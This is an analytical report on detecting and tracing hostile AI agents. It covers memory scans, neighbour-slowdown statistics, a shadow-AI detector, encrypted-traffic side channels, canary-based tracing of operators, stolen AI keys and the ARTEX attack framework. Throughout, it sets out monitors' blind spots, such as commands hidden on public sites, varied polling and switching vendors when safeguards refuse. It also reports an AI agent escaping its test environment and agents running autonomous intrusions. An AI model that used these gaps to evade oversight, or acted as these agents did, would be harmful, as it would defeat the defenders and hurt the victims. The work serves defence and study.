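Cryptocurrency mining is easier to detect, and researchers have published error rates for detecting it. Miners earn money by having computers solve puzzles by trial and error, and criminals often do this on hijacked machines. A mining program repeats one known calculation for hours or days, and it usually reports to a mining pool, a service that lets miners combine their efforts and share the rewards.

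*RADS* (2018), a system that monitors each virtual machine in a data centre for cryptocurrency mining and for attacks that flood a target with traffic, had an accuracy of 90 to 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 0 to 3 per cent. Its designers were particularly concerned about sudden bursts of legitimate work, which can cause frequent false alarms in such systems. They point out that an operator who responds to a false alarm may interrupt a customer's applications unnecessarily.

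Google Cloud's hypervisor scans the memory of each running virtual machine every 30 minutes for known mining software. Customers of its premium security service get these scans unless they turn the feature off. Where possible, the scan also identifies the process responsible, so the defender can stop that program and leave the rest of the account alone. It cannot scan "confidential" virtual machines, which encrypt their memory, so for those a defender needs other evidence, such as attestation.

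Scanning memory can detect cryptocurrency mining because mining software contains recognisable code. A hostile agent may contain no such code, because it can run on the same openly published model and agent software as the tenant next to it and differ only in its instructions. A scan for known programs would then flag both tenants or neither.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to check each suspicion before acting on it. In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) first used a classifier to pick out encrypted connections that looked like mining. Their system then contacted the server at the other end, posing as a miner, and checked whether the server replied as a mining pool would. They report that this second step cut false positive rates from an industry average of around 30 per cent to below 5 per cent. Their test data contained similar amounts of mining and ordinary traffic,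 so precision would be lower on a real network, where mining is rarer.

The check works because the server does nothing but run a mining pool. An AI agent, however, may connect to a server run by an ordinary AI company with millions of customers. A reply from that server would confirm that the tenant uses AI, but not that the tenant uses it to attack anyone.

### Finding the neighbour behind a slowdown

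Sometimes the first sign of trouble is that other tenants' programs slow down. In *Causal Inference for Quantifying Noisy Neighbor Effects in Multi-Tenant Cloud Environments*, Schiavo, Milanezi and colleagues (2026) tested whether statistics could identify the tenant responsible. They ran five tenants on one server: four did steady work, and the fifth could be made to overload the processor, memory, disk or network. When the fifth tenant overloaded all of these at once, the tenant that relied most on the disk lost 68 per cent of its disk throughput, despite limits meant to protect tenants from each other.

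To trace the cause, they used a Granger causality test, which checks whether tenant B's next reading can be predicted better from both tenants' past readings than from B's alone. If adding tenant A's readings improves the prediction by more than chance would explain, the test records a link from A to B. In all ten rounds, the test found links from the overloading tenant to the others but none in the opposite direction. With every resource under load, that tenant had 12 to 15 outgoing links, while the others averaged three to five.

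However, the test also found about 20 links when the fifth tenant was doing nothing, compared with 35 at the worst point. A defender who treated a single link as proof would blame innocent tenants. Testing many pairs of readings is expected to produce some false links, and two tenants' activity can also rise and fall in sequence because they serve the same customers. Schiavo and colleagues describe their results as proof of cause, which is reasonable because they switched the overload on and off themselves, but a defender looking at an unfamiliar server has only the statistics.

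Only the operator of the shared server can run this analysis, since it needs readings from every tenant. Even a correct result is weak evidence of hostility, because a large overnight backup can slow the neighbours as much as an attack can. Limiting the tenant's disk or processor time would help the neighbours in both cases, and the operator would not have to decide whether the tenant was hostile.

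### Looking inside the machine

A tenant can examine its own machines far more closely than its provider can, and so can a company checking its employees' computers. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, built a program called Agent Detector to find AI agents that employees use without their employer's approval. It scans Windows computers once an hour and combines six layers of evidence:

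1. Identity: a program's name, location and publisher.
2. Activity: how the program started, and which other programs it has started in turn.
3. Network: which outside services it is connected to.
4. Installation: which applications and extensions are on the computer.
5. Configuration: settings and folders that agents use, such as the address of an AI service.
6. History: traces of programs that ran recently.

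Commercial agents are fairly easy to find this way. On the test computer, the coding agent Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. A home-made agent can be a short script, and the one in the test left evidence in only two layers. It was connected to an AI service and had started a command shell, which runs typed instructions.

Canale and Soulis argue that a detector needs to know which service a program contacts as well as how the program behaves. They distinguish a program's behaviour, such as the programs it starts and the timing of its connections, from its identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Suppose an agent and an ordinary script behave identically, except that the agent contacts an AI model and the script contacts a software library. Any test that uses only behaviour must give the same result for both, so it either misses the agent or wrongly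 flags the script. They call such pairs "behavioural twins". They accept that subtler behaviour, such as the timing of a model's replies, might separate many real agents from real scripts.

They tested the detector on 12 simulated agents and nine benign workloads, running each five times. Three of the benign workloads behaved almost identically to agents. Five were routine programming tasks, such as downloading code or installing software packages. The ninth was a script that repeatedly ran git, a tool for tracking changes to code, on a computer with a leftover setting for an AI service.

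For comparison, Canale and Soulis also tried two simple rules that looked for programs with an encrypted web connection and a command shell. Both rules flagged all three twins and npm install, which installs packages, making four false alarms among the nine benign programs. The broader rule also flagged the code editor VS Code and part of Windows. Agent Detector flagged none of the nine, and it found all 12 agents in most of their runs.

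An earlier version of Agent Detector flagged the git script because it counted any program with the leftover setting as connected to an AI service. Canale and Soulis corrected this after seeing the result, so the ninth workload shows that the correction works but is no longer an independent test.

Nine workloads are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the detector wrongly flags a share p of benign workloads, the chance that nine independent ones all pass is (1 − p)⁹, which is about 5 per cent when p is 28 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, zero false alarms in nine is therefore compatible with a false positive rate of up to 28 per cent, or 31 per cent without the git script. The five repetitions hardly help, because a program that passes once will probably pass again. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would require about 300 different benign workloads with no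 false alarms, and those workloads would have to be typical of what people run.

The detector can also miss agents, especially those active only briefly. Canale and Soulis scanned an intermittently connected agent at 40 random moments and detected it 15 times. If an AI service shares its network addresses with unrelated websites, the detector has to rely on the computer's temporary record of the names it has looked up, and in their tests those entries expired within five minutes. The detector also cannot examine programs inside a virtual machine on the same computer.

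Even a perfect version would detect agents whether or not they were hostile. Canale and Soulis designed it to show the user a notice, so an employee can dismiss a false alarm with a click. Deleting programs on the same evidence would be much harder to defend. Approval does not make an agent safe either. Mandiant's testers turned a coding assistant against its owner, even though the company had chosen to use it.

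Even a version of the detector built for Hugging Face's workers would probably also have missed the programs that OpenAI's agents left there. Those programs took their commands from Hugging Face's own site, so they had no connection to an AI service for the detector to find.

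## Evidence from network traffic

The programs on Hugging Face's workers still had to fetch commands and send back results over a network. A cloud provider, an internet provider or a company's own network staff can record this traffic without accessing the machine at either end.

### What encryption leaves visible

Most web traffic uses TLS encryption, which hides the contents of messages. The data travels in packets, which still show the addresses of their sender and receiver so that the network can deliver them. An observer along the route can also record each packet's size, direction and arrival time, as well as the total volume of traffic.

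At the start of a connection, the connecting program usually sends an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods it supports. According to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), the contents and order of this list often indicate particular software, and a tool named JA4 condenses them into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint may expose a script posing as an ordinary browser, but it cannot identify the script's owner, because other people who use the same software will probably have the same fingerprint.

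The opening message has traditionally also named the website the program is contacting. A newer standard hides the name, but Canale and Soulis note that the destination address or the program's earlier lookup of the name may still reveal it. They also note that a network record shows which machine opened a connection but not which program on it. An approved assistant and a hostile script look alike in such a record if they use the same AI service from the same server. A model that runs on the machine itself needs no outside connection.

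### The pattern of a streamed answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and most services send each token, or a small group of tokens, as soon as it is ready. TLS adds a fixed number of bytes to each message, so longer words still make larger messages. If an answer begins "The patient recovered", and encryption and packaging add 100 bytes to each word, an observer sees messages of 103, 108 and 110 bytes. After subtracting the added bytes and the spaces, the observer can tell that the words have three, seven and nine letters. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers used such sequences to reconstruct 27 per cent of AI assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53 per cent.

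Packet timing varies from model to model. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten openly published models. The typical gap between packets ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds. Their classifier identified the correct model 97.7 per cent of the time, relying mainly on bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. The total volume of a reply, used alone, gave an accuracy of only 23 per cent.

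The conditions of this test were favourable. The researchers ran all ten models on their own server, and the classifier had to choose one of the ten, so it would have named a model even for traffic from a program that used no AI. Accuracy fell only to 92 per cent with 20 candidate models, but adding instructions around the prompts, which an attacker could easily do, cut it from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent.

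Pouryousef and colleagues also tried to recognise six kinds of prompt, including adversarial requests, the closest thing in their data to hostile use. From the reply traffic alone, the classifier found 71 per cent of the adversarial requests, and 66 per cent of the prompts it labelled adversarial really were. One in six of the test prompts was adversarial. If one in 1,000 were, then at the same error rates only about 1 per cent of the prompts labelled adversarial would really be adversarial.

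### Whisper Leak and the rare conversation

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) examines what happens when the target is rare, using the example of an observer who wants to know when somebody asks a chatbot whether money laundering is legal. The two Microsoft researchers prepared 100 wordings of the question and put each one to 28 commercial models up to 100 times, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies and tested them on wordings not used in training.

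In these recordings, almost half the conversations were about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a network with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every target conversation. The table groups their projections by recall (the true positive rate).

| Recall | Models with a projected precision of 100 per cent | Projected precision for the other models |
|---|---|---|
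| 5 per cent | 20 of 28 | 0.1 to 2.3 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 17 of 28 | 0.1 to 4.0 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 17 of 28 | 0.1 to 1.5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 8 of 28 | 0 to 10.5 per cent |

For 17 of the models, an observer willing to miss at least four in five target conversations could apparently avoid false alarms altogether. The gap in precision between 10.5 and 100 per cent is suspicious, and the size of the test probably explains it. A fifth of the 11,716 ordinary questions is about 2,343, so one false alarm in the test corresponds to 4.27 among 10,000 conversations. If there is one target for every 10,000 ordinary conversations, a classifier that finds half the targets would then have a precision of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.27), or 10.5 per cent, which is the projected figure for four of the models.

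A precision of 100 per cent therefore seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in roughly 2,300 ordinary conversations. At 95 per cent confidence, that result is compatible with a true rate of almost 13 false alarms per 10,000. At a recall of 20 per cent, precision could then be as low as 1.5 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or warn that they are extrapolating and recommend a conservative reading. Their study is good evidence that encrypted replies leak their topic, but it does not show that a defender could safely act on one flagged conversation among 10,000.

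Watching the same user repeatedly could make an observer more confident about the topic of the user's requests, and an agent that makes thousands of requests would provide more data. But repeated flags wouldn't make the user more likely to be hostile. A bank's compliance department may ask about money laundering every day, for example, and a security company's agent may ask about break-ins.

This evidence may also become scarcer. McDonald and Bar Or present the method as a threat to privacy, since a government could use it to find dissidents, and they warned the affected companies in June 2025. CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic* reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have introduced countermeasures, while other companies declined or did not respond. One countermeasure, adding text of random length to each message, lowered the classifier's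 overall score from 97.5 to 92.9 out of 100 in a test on one model. Another, sending tokens in groups of five or more, removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. Someone running a hostile model on rented hardware could adopt the same measures.

### Recognising individual agents

Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots because they also search the web, run code and fetch files. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried to recognise 50 popular agents from OpenAI's store by the traffic between each agent and its user. They counted the packets and bytes sent in each direction in 1,800 short time windows and trained a classifier on these counts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.866. The score fell slightly, to 0.848, when they added agents absent from the training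 data.

The fall would probably be much steeper on a real network. Only 428 recordings came from unfamiliar agents, compared with 7,311 from the 50 familiar ones, whereas most of a cloud provider's traffic comes from software it has never studied. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that each user talked to one agent at a time. They wrote prompts to bring out each agent's special functions and left out agents that had none. Even so, the classifier tended to confuse agents that mostly produced plain text.

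Changing how agents work together can have a larger effect. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software bugs or analysing contracts. When they trained and tested their classifier on teams with the same structure, it identified the task 83 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 52 per cent when they trained it on teams with a central planner and tested it on teams whose members talked directly to each other, or the reverse. A hostile group that reorganised itself might therefore become much harder to recognise from its traffic, even if it wasn't trying to hide.

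Monitoring of this kind also intrudes on the privacy of every innocent tenant. Zhang and colleagues asked 49 people which agents they preferred to use. From the answers alone, they could guess a person's type of occupation within three tries 69 per cent of the time.

### Why an address is a poor identity

Many people may share an IP address, which weakens it as evidence, though it can seem firmer than packet timing because an attacker needs a working address to receive replies. A home router gives a whole household one public address, and many internet providers use carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT) to put many households behind one address without telling them. Cloudflare gives the example of several people in one apartment building whose combined requests to the same website look like a bot's. Cloud tenants also share an address when a gateway passes on traffic from many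 machines under its own address.

In its 2025 study, Cloudflare trained a classifier to find shared addresses. The training data covered more than 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 addresses belonging to private networks and relays, and almost 900,000 that were not shared on a large scale. The strongest sign of sharing was varied traffic. Thousands of households sharing an address use many kinds of device and visit unrelated websites, while a rented machine that scans for weaknesses may send just as many requests with little variety. The classifier was 98 per cent accurate, so it is a useful check before a defender blocks anything.

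Cloudflare then found that bots accounted for an average of 7 per cent of requests from CGNAT addresses and 13.1 per cent from the rest. Websites nevertheless imposed rate limits, which cap the number of requests they accept, on CGNAT addresses three times as often. Cloudflare thinks this is probably because many people's legitimate requests together exceed limits meant for one person. The median bot rates were almost identical, at 4.8 and 4.7 per cent, but the averages differed because some unshared addresses sent only bot traffic.

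Rate limiting is among the mildest strikes, but here it affected the wrong people often enough to show up in a global network's statistics. It also affected regions unevenly, because African internet providers rely heavily on CGNAT and put more users behind each shared address than providers elsewhere do.

When a cloud customer switches off a virtual machine, the provider commonly returns its IP address to a pool and gives it to another customer, sometimes within minutes. A hostile tenant can exploit this by starting and stopping machines to get new addresses. The next customer to receive an old address inherits any blocks on it, so blocks should have an expiry date. A victim who reports an address to a cloud provider should include the exact time of the attack so that the provider can look up who held the address then.

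The destination's address has similar weaknesses. Many websites use content delivery networks, which store copies of their pages and serve thousands of unrelated sites from the same addresses. Blocking an address to stop one site also blocks the others that share it, as has happened in Spain and Italy. Some AI companies publish address ranges that serve only their models, which makes connections to them easy to recognise. However, Canale and Soulis point out that an agent can go through an aggregator, a company that resells access to many models, or through a relay with an innocuous name. A connection to a known AI address is therefore good evidence that a machine uses a model, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

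### Commands on public websites

An attacker can keep suspicious destinations out of a hijacked machine's traffic by leaving instructions on an ordinary public website, as the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did. The machine and the attacker visit the same page but never contact each other directly, so the traffic contains no address belonging to the attacker.

Encryption makes this harder to stop because a network observer can usually see that a machine is connected to a code-sharing site, but not which page it is reading. Blocking the site for an entire company would interrupt everyone who uses it for work, so it is much safer to block it for one machine, provided that machine has no legitimate need for it. Hugging Face's workers did need the site, since the agents' commands were on Hugging Face itself.

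The site's owner is better placed than the network observer. It can remove one page or suspend one account, and its logs record the address the operator posted from, although that may be another relay. But the owner first has to learn which page to look at, and the operator can quickly create more pages.

A program that checks for commands at fixed intervals produces regular traffic, every five seconds in the Hugging Face case. Email programs, update checkers and tools that check whether a website is working do the same. Regular traffic is a good reason to examine a machine, but a defender who disconnected every machine that produced it would cut off many harmless office machines. An attacker can also avoid the pattern by varying the interval.

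### Inferring intent from traffic

In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether traffic reveals hostile intent. They recorded 3,114 runs by AI agents. Most were ordinary jobs such as answering questions or writing code, but 416 involved one of three kinds of misuse: breaking into a website, writing malicious code or trying to escape from a sandbox. They then had 13 existing traffic-analysis methods each label 209 test runs as malicious or benign, with the network addresses hidden.

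All 13 methods were more than 90 per cent accurate, but a method that flagged nothing would have scored 90.4 per cent, because 189 of the 209 test runs were benign. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the 20 malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting, which other researchers had developed to recognise websites, was one of the better methods. It caught 17 malicious runs and wrongly flagged two benign ones. At those error rates, if one run in 1,000 were malicious, about 7 per cent of the runs it flagged would be malicious. The true figure could be considerably higher or lower, because there were so few test runs.

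Detection depended heavily on the type of misuse. Four methods caught nearly all the website break-ins but none of the runs that involved malicious code or escape attempts. A break-in sends probing requests across the network, whereas an agent writing malicious code exchanges the same sort of traffic with its model as an agent writing a payroll program. Other methods did fairly well on all three types, possibly because the malicious runs involved more repeated attempts and changes of strategy. However, each kind of task in the test had also appeared in training, so the result is little evidence of how well these methods would detect an unfamiliar attack.

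Traffic alone can therefore give a defender good grounds for thinking that a machine is communicating with a model or probing a website. It cannot establish who is giving the instructions, because someone using a stolen account sends requests to the same service as the owner does. It also cannot establish whether the probing is allowed. Li and colleagues' agents broke into Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web application that people use to practise hacking. The researchers labelled those runs malicious, but a student doing homework could have produced the same packets.

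## Tracing activity to one operator across accounts and providers

Network traffic doesn't show who is directing an agent. That information usually exists, but it is split between two organisations. The victim of an attack has a record of the commands, the addresses they came from and the accounts they misused. The vendor, the company that serves the model, has the text of the agent's requests and the account that sent them. The victim doesn't know which vendor to ask, and the vendor doesn't know which of its many sessions (series of exchanges between an agent and the model) belong to the attack. Hugging Face, for example, had contained the intrusion on its machines a week before anyone connected it to OpenAI.

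Investigators can already trace activity to an operator by combining server logs, payment records and court orders, but they must start over for each case. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a shortcut that involves planting signals, called canaries, where an agent will read them. The vendor can then find a canary in its logs, next to the account that paid for the request.

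### From an attack to an account in four steps

The protocol needs an authority, which could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or another body that vendors have agreed to deal with. After a victim reports an attack, the trace proceeds as follows:

1. Inject. The authority works out what the agent reads and puts a canary there. If the agent answers messages or phone calls, the authority can simply contact it. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next, such as the next server in a range the agent is scanning, and leave the canary there with a trigger that records when the agent reads it.
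2. Request. The authority sends the canary to the vendor, along with a short period of time around the moment of reading. It may have to ask several vendors, because it may not know whose model the agent uses.
3. Search. Each vendor looks for the canary in the sessions that were active during that period, which is far less work than searching all its logs.
4. Return. The search produces a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. The vendor can warn the account's owner, slow or suspend the account, or give the result to the authority for a legal investigation.

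Because the vendor does the searching, the authority doesn't see the sessions of unrelated customers, and honest customers don't have to register their agents in advance. If the authority is wrong about where the agent will go, the agent never reads the canary. Chocron and colleagues point out that this mistake makes the trace fail but doesn't incriminate anyone.

That holds only if nobody else gives the marked text to a model. A marked web page might also reach a search company's AI crawler or a student's research assistant. Hugging Face's responders sent records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, so a canary in those records would have led to the victim's account as well as the attacker's. The short search period reduces this risk, and someone at the vendor can read the matching session before acting on it.

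The protocol also relies on an honest vendor. In the Hugging Face case OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so a trace would have worked only if the company had searched the records of its own tests and reported what it found.

### Exact codes and combinations of properties

Chocron and colleagues use two types of canary. A lexical canary is an exact string, such as an invented reference number in a message to customer support. The vendor can find it with an ordinary text search. A code of six random letters and digits has about 2.2 billion possible values, so it is very unlikely to appear in an innocent session by chance. In the tests, the search found every code the researchers had put into a conversation or a practice website's replies.

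An exact code can get lost before it reaches the model even if nobody tries to remove it. Speech recognition may transcribe a reference number incorrectly, and an agent that summarises a web page before using it may leave the code out. In tests where a language model extracted the useful text from marked pages, the eight most durable kinds of visible code each survived more than 60 per cent of the time.

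A semantic canary is a property of the content that remains when the wording changes, such as the caller's mood in a phone conversation or the purpose of a web page. The vendor needs a classifier to recognise it. A single property identifies nobody, since many callers are angry, so the authority uses a combination:

- It prepares a list of properties that suit the situation. The researchers' lists had 30 for conversations and 28 for web pages.
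- It draws k of them at random, keeps the draw secret from the operator, and writes content that has all k.
- The vendor's classifier looks for those k properties in every session from the relevant period. A session matches if the classifier finds at least m of them.

Requiring only m of the k properties allows for one that the agent loses or the classifier misses, but it also makes accidental matches more likely. Suppose k is 5, m is 4, and each property occurs by chance in 20 per cent of innocent sessions, independently of the others. The probability that an innocent session has all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. The probability that it has exactly four is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8, or 0.0064. About 0.7 per cent of innocent sessions would therefore match. If m were 3, the figure would be 5.8 per cent.

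### Measured error rates

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries on conversations, web pages and cyber sessions. A language model wrote the conversations, which were between a user and an assistant. The web pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In the cyber sessions, a small AI agent attacked 15 practice websites that the researchers had built. The table shows the main results and some from stricter settings.

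| Material | Properties required | Marked sessions found (true positive rate) | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9 per cent | 10.6 per cent |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7 per cent | 0.23 per cent |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0 per cent | 0.20 per cent |
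| Cyber sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4 per cent | 3.6 per cent |
| Cyber sessions | 7 of 7 | 96.9 per cent | 1.8 per cent |

With four of five properties required, the false positive rates for web pages and cyber sessions are well above the 0.7 per cent in the example. The main reason is probably that the properties don't occur independently. A page with a product catalogue, for instance, is more likely to have long menus. In an unmarked cyber session, the classifier found 6.3 of the 28 properties on average, or 22.5 per cent. As a rough check, if each property occurred independently with that frequency, about 1 per cent of sessions would match on at least four of five, less than a third of the measured false positive rate.

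The vendor can reduce false matches by requiring more properties, but it then misses more of the marked sessions. Getting the false match rate below 1 per cent for web pages raises the share of marked sessions it misses from 3 per cent to 23 per cent. For conversations, the share it misses rises from under 4 per cent to 21 per cent. If the vendor has many thousands of sessions running at once, even a small false match rate produces a long list of innocent ones, so Chocron and colleagues treat the result as a list of candidates for people to review.

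The cyber sessions seem to avoid this trade-off, since requiring all seven properties lowered the false positive rate to 1.8 per cent and still found 96.9 per cent of marked sessions. However, 1.8 per cent is still high, and the researchers got below 1 per cent only by making the classifier itself more cautious. With five of seven properties required, the more cautious classifier had a false positive rate of 0.7 per cent, but the vendor then missed 16 per cent of marked sessions.

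The cyber figures also rest on very little data. The true positive rate of 96.4 per cent corresponds to 27 sessions out of 28. The false positive rate comes from 150 unmarked sessions, so a single false match changes it by about 0.7 percentage points. Five or six matches in 150 are compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 8 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater, because the agent attacked the same 15 websites repeatedly. By contrast, the rates for conversations and web pages each come from at least 180,000 unmarked examples.

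Another problem is that the marked web pages and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more chances to find any given property. Chocron and colleagues did not compare texts of equal length, and they acknowledge that this difference may explain some of the apparent success. Long innocent sessions could also match more often than the table suggests. This would matter in practice because an agent that works for days produces far more text than one that spends a few minutes on a practice website.

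An operator who knew the full list of properties could reduce recovery under the main settings to 94 per cent for web pages, 71 per cent for cyber sessions and 19 per cent for conversations.

The protocol covers only models that a vendor serves, including openly published models that a company hosts for customers. Operators can also change vendors during a campaign. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point examined ten attack systems that their operators had left exposed, and found that Chinese models were the most common. When an Anthropic model's safeguards got in the way, one operator switched to more permissive Chinese models. A trace that involved only Anthropic would have covered only the beginning of that campaign.

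### When the account belongs to another victim

A correct match identifies an account, but the account's owner may have nothing to do with the attack. Attackers steal access keys to other people's AI accounts, or use model servers left open to the internet, and the owner pays for the usage. Security companies call this LLMjacking.

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec recorded an example with a honeypot, a decoy for studying attackers, that posed as an unprotected AI service. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026), an attack tool sent the decoy the full instructions that the tool's operators meant for a real model. The instructions included about 74 tools and permission to take up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. In a mode the operators called "Skynet", the model was to keep looking for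 new targets, infecting them and installing cryptocurrency-mining software.

If the decoy had been a real company's gateway to a commercial model, a canary would have led to that company's account. Cancelling the stolen key or closing the open gateway would have stopped the attack without interrupting the company's own work. Zenity's *Bring Your Own Agent* reports three more operators who used the security company's decoy servers in this way between March and May 2026. Two of them ran frameworks made for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission.

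Symantec's decoy also shows how hard it is to tell whether two requests come from the same operator. A day after the instructions arrived, a request to decode a string of text came from a different address. The string was a script for installing mining software, apparently written for camera servers. The two requests had a similar aim and came close together, but two unrelated operators could easily have produced the same pattern, because such mining is common and the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec did not say how many attackers were behind the traffic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) adds that the decoy never ran the tools. The instructions are therefore good evidence of what the operators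 wanted to do, but not of how many machines they infected.

### Following a planted key

Fake access keys can provide a firmer link. A defender leaves a unique key on a decoy, and any use of that key elsewhere must trace back to whoever took it. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026), describes decoys stocked with fake keys for Amazon's cloud. Over six days, six machines rented from Google Cloud took 53 of the keys. Somebody tried each stolen key on Amazon's cheapest text-generating model within ten seconds of its theft.

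In one case, the attempt to use the stolen key came from a machine that had never contacted the decoys. A defender who looked only at the decoys' visitors would have missed it. The key links this machine to the theft much more securely than similar behaviour could, and ten seconds leaves a thief little time to sell the key to someone else.

The six Google Cloud machines all requested similar lists of files, began with the same unusual test request and went on to try the same model. hrbrmstr concludes that one operator was running one script. That is plausible, particularly as all six machines came from the same cloud provider, but two people with copies of the script would produce much the same activity.

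The machines also sent false names. Software that visits a website usually sends a name that identifies it, and in each run this script sent between 43 and 473 different names, including those of crawlers belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A defender who believed the names would have blamed those companies and might have blocked their real crawlers.

### What a vendor can see across its customers' victims

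A vendor can sometimes connect attacks without a canary, because it holds the instructions for all of them. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its programming agent, and uncovered an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* quotes Anthropic's findings that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and its high-confidence assessment that the operators were a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

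Anthropic could see instructions concerning all 30 targeted organisations, while any one of them could have seen only the intrusion into its own network from its own logs. Anthropic had the same advantage in a case it tracks as GTG-2002, in which a single criminal used Claude Code for data theft and extortion. That operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions.

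The purpose was not obvious from the instructions, however. The spies told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, which a real tester might also write. The number and variety of targets were suspicious, but large testing firms also have many clients, so the vendor would need to ask the targeted organisations whether they had hired testers.

Attributing a set of accounts to a government takes further evidence. The accounts can show that the same people probably directed several intrusions, but not who employs them. Outsiders also have trouble checking an attribution, because the vendor has the logs and can rarely publish them without exposing victims and customers.

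A list of hacking techniques doesn't distinguish operators well. Anthropic compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and every one fitted an existing category. The most dangerous operators differed from the rest in how they used an AI agent to coordinate the techniques, and the catalogue has no entry for that.

Trend Micro, another security company, tracked two campaigns in which AI agents attacked the victims' internal networks through similar tunnels and with four of the same hacking tools. It concluded that the campaigns were probably the work of separate groups despite these similarities, mainly because one operated in Spanish and the other in Portuguese. Language is not conclusive, since one group can have members who speak different languages. But the case shows the risk of grouping attackers by their methods, because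 two groups may come up with similar tactics independently.

### ARTEX and the weakness of a shared tool

A hacking tool helps link attacks to one group if only that group has it. ARTEX is much less useful for this because almost anyone can get it. A developer known as Autumn-27 released this AI-driven penetration testing framework as open-source software in July 2026. The user sets a goal, and a team of AI agents plans and carries out the attack using whichever commercial or open model the user has chosen. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the developer withdrew it on 8 October after attackers began using it, but copies and modified versions remain available.

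Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports more than 12,000 forks, or separate copies of the code, by the time of the withdrawal, and describes a wide range of users. CrowdStrike linked the tool to an apparently financially motivated attack on a South Korean finance company, and Microsoft linked it to a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. A security researcher was using ARTEX to evaluate AI agents when one escaped its test environment and broke into a sales application at WorkOS, a company that makes software for developers. WorkOS then began running ARTEX against its own systems to look for weaknesses.

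A defender who treated ARTEX as proof of hostility would therefore have put WorkOS in the same category as the spies. It would also have been wrong to treat ARTEX as the mark of a single group, since that would have lumped together criminals, spies and a careless researcher.

Internet scans give some idea of how many machines such a defender might hit. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control panel open to the public. Of these, 155 (10.6 per cent) also ran at least one other program that Censys classifies as a threat. That share doesn't measure how many of the machines were criminal, because a criminal may run nothing but ARTEX, and the other programs include some that honest testers use, such as a scanner by ARTEX's own developer.

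About 650 of the machines were in two blocks of identically configured hosting. One operator might have controlled all 650, which would make the blocks a tempting target. A hosting company might equally have been renting out machines with ARTEX already installed, in which case the 650 could have hundreds of different users. A scan from outside can't distinguish these cases, but the hosting company could by checking how many customers were paying for the machines.

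### The agents' own notes

Amazon obtained more detailed evidence from decoys. Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that between 3 October and 5 November 2026, AI agents sent the decoys requests that included "operating memory" from attack campaigns run on ARTEX. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains that the decoys looked like services that give access to language models. The agents used them as they would a real model, and so sent Amazon records that named hundreds of targets.

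In the largest campaign, agents searched for AI applications exposed to the internet, stole their access keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents ran on keys from this pool while they searched for more. A canary placed in front of these agents might lead to many accounts, each belonging to a different victim. But if the same canary appeared in requests made with 20 stolen keys, the vendor would have good reason to think one campaign was using them all, and could cancel them together.

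Amazon was careful about what the notes proved. It had moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved and could not verify what the agents said they had achieved on other people's systems, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026). This caution is justified because agents misjudge their own success. In one cryptocurrency campaign that Check Point examined, which earned nothing, agents produced 400,791 messages and sometimes mistook an ordinary server reply for a successful theft.

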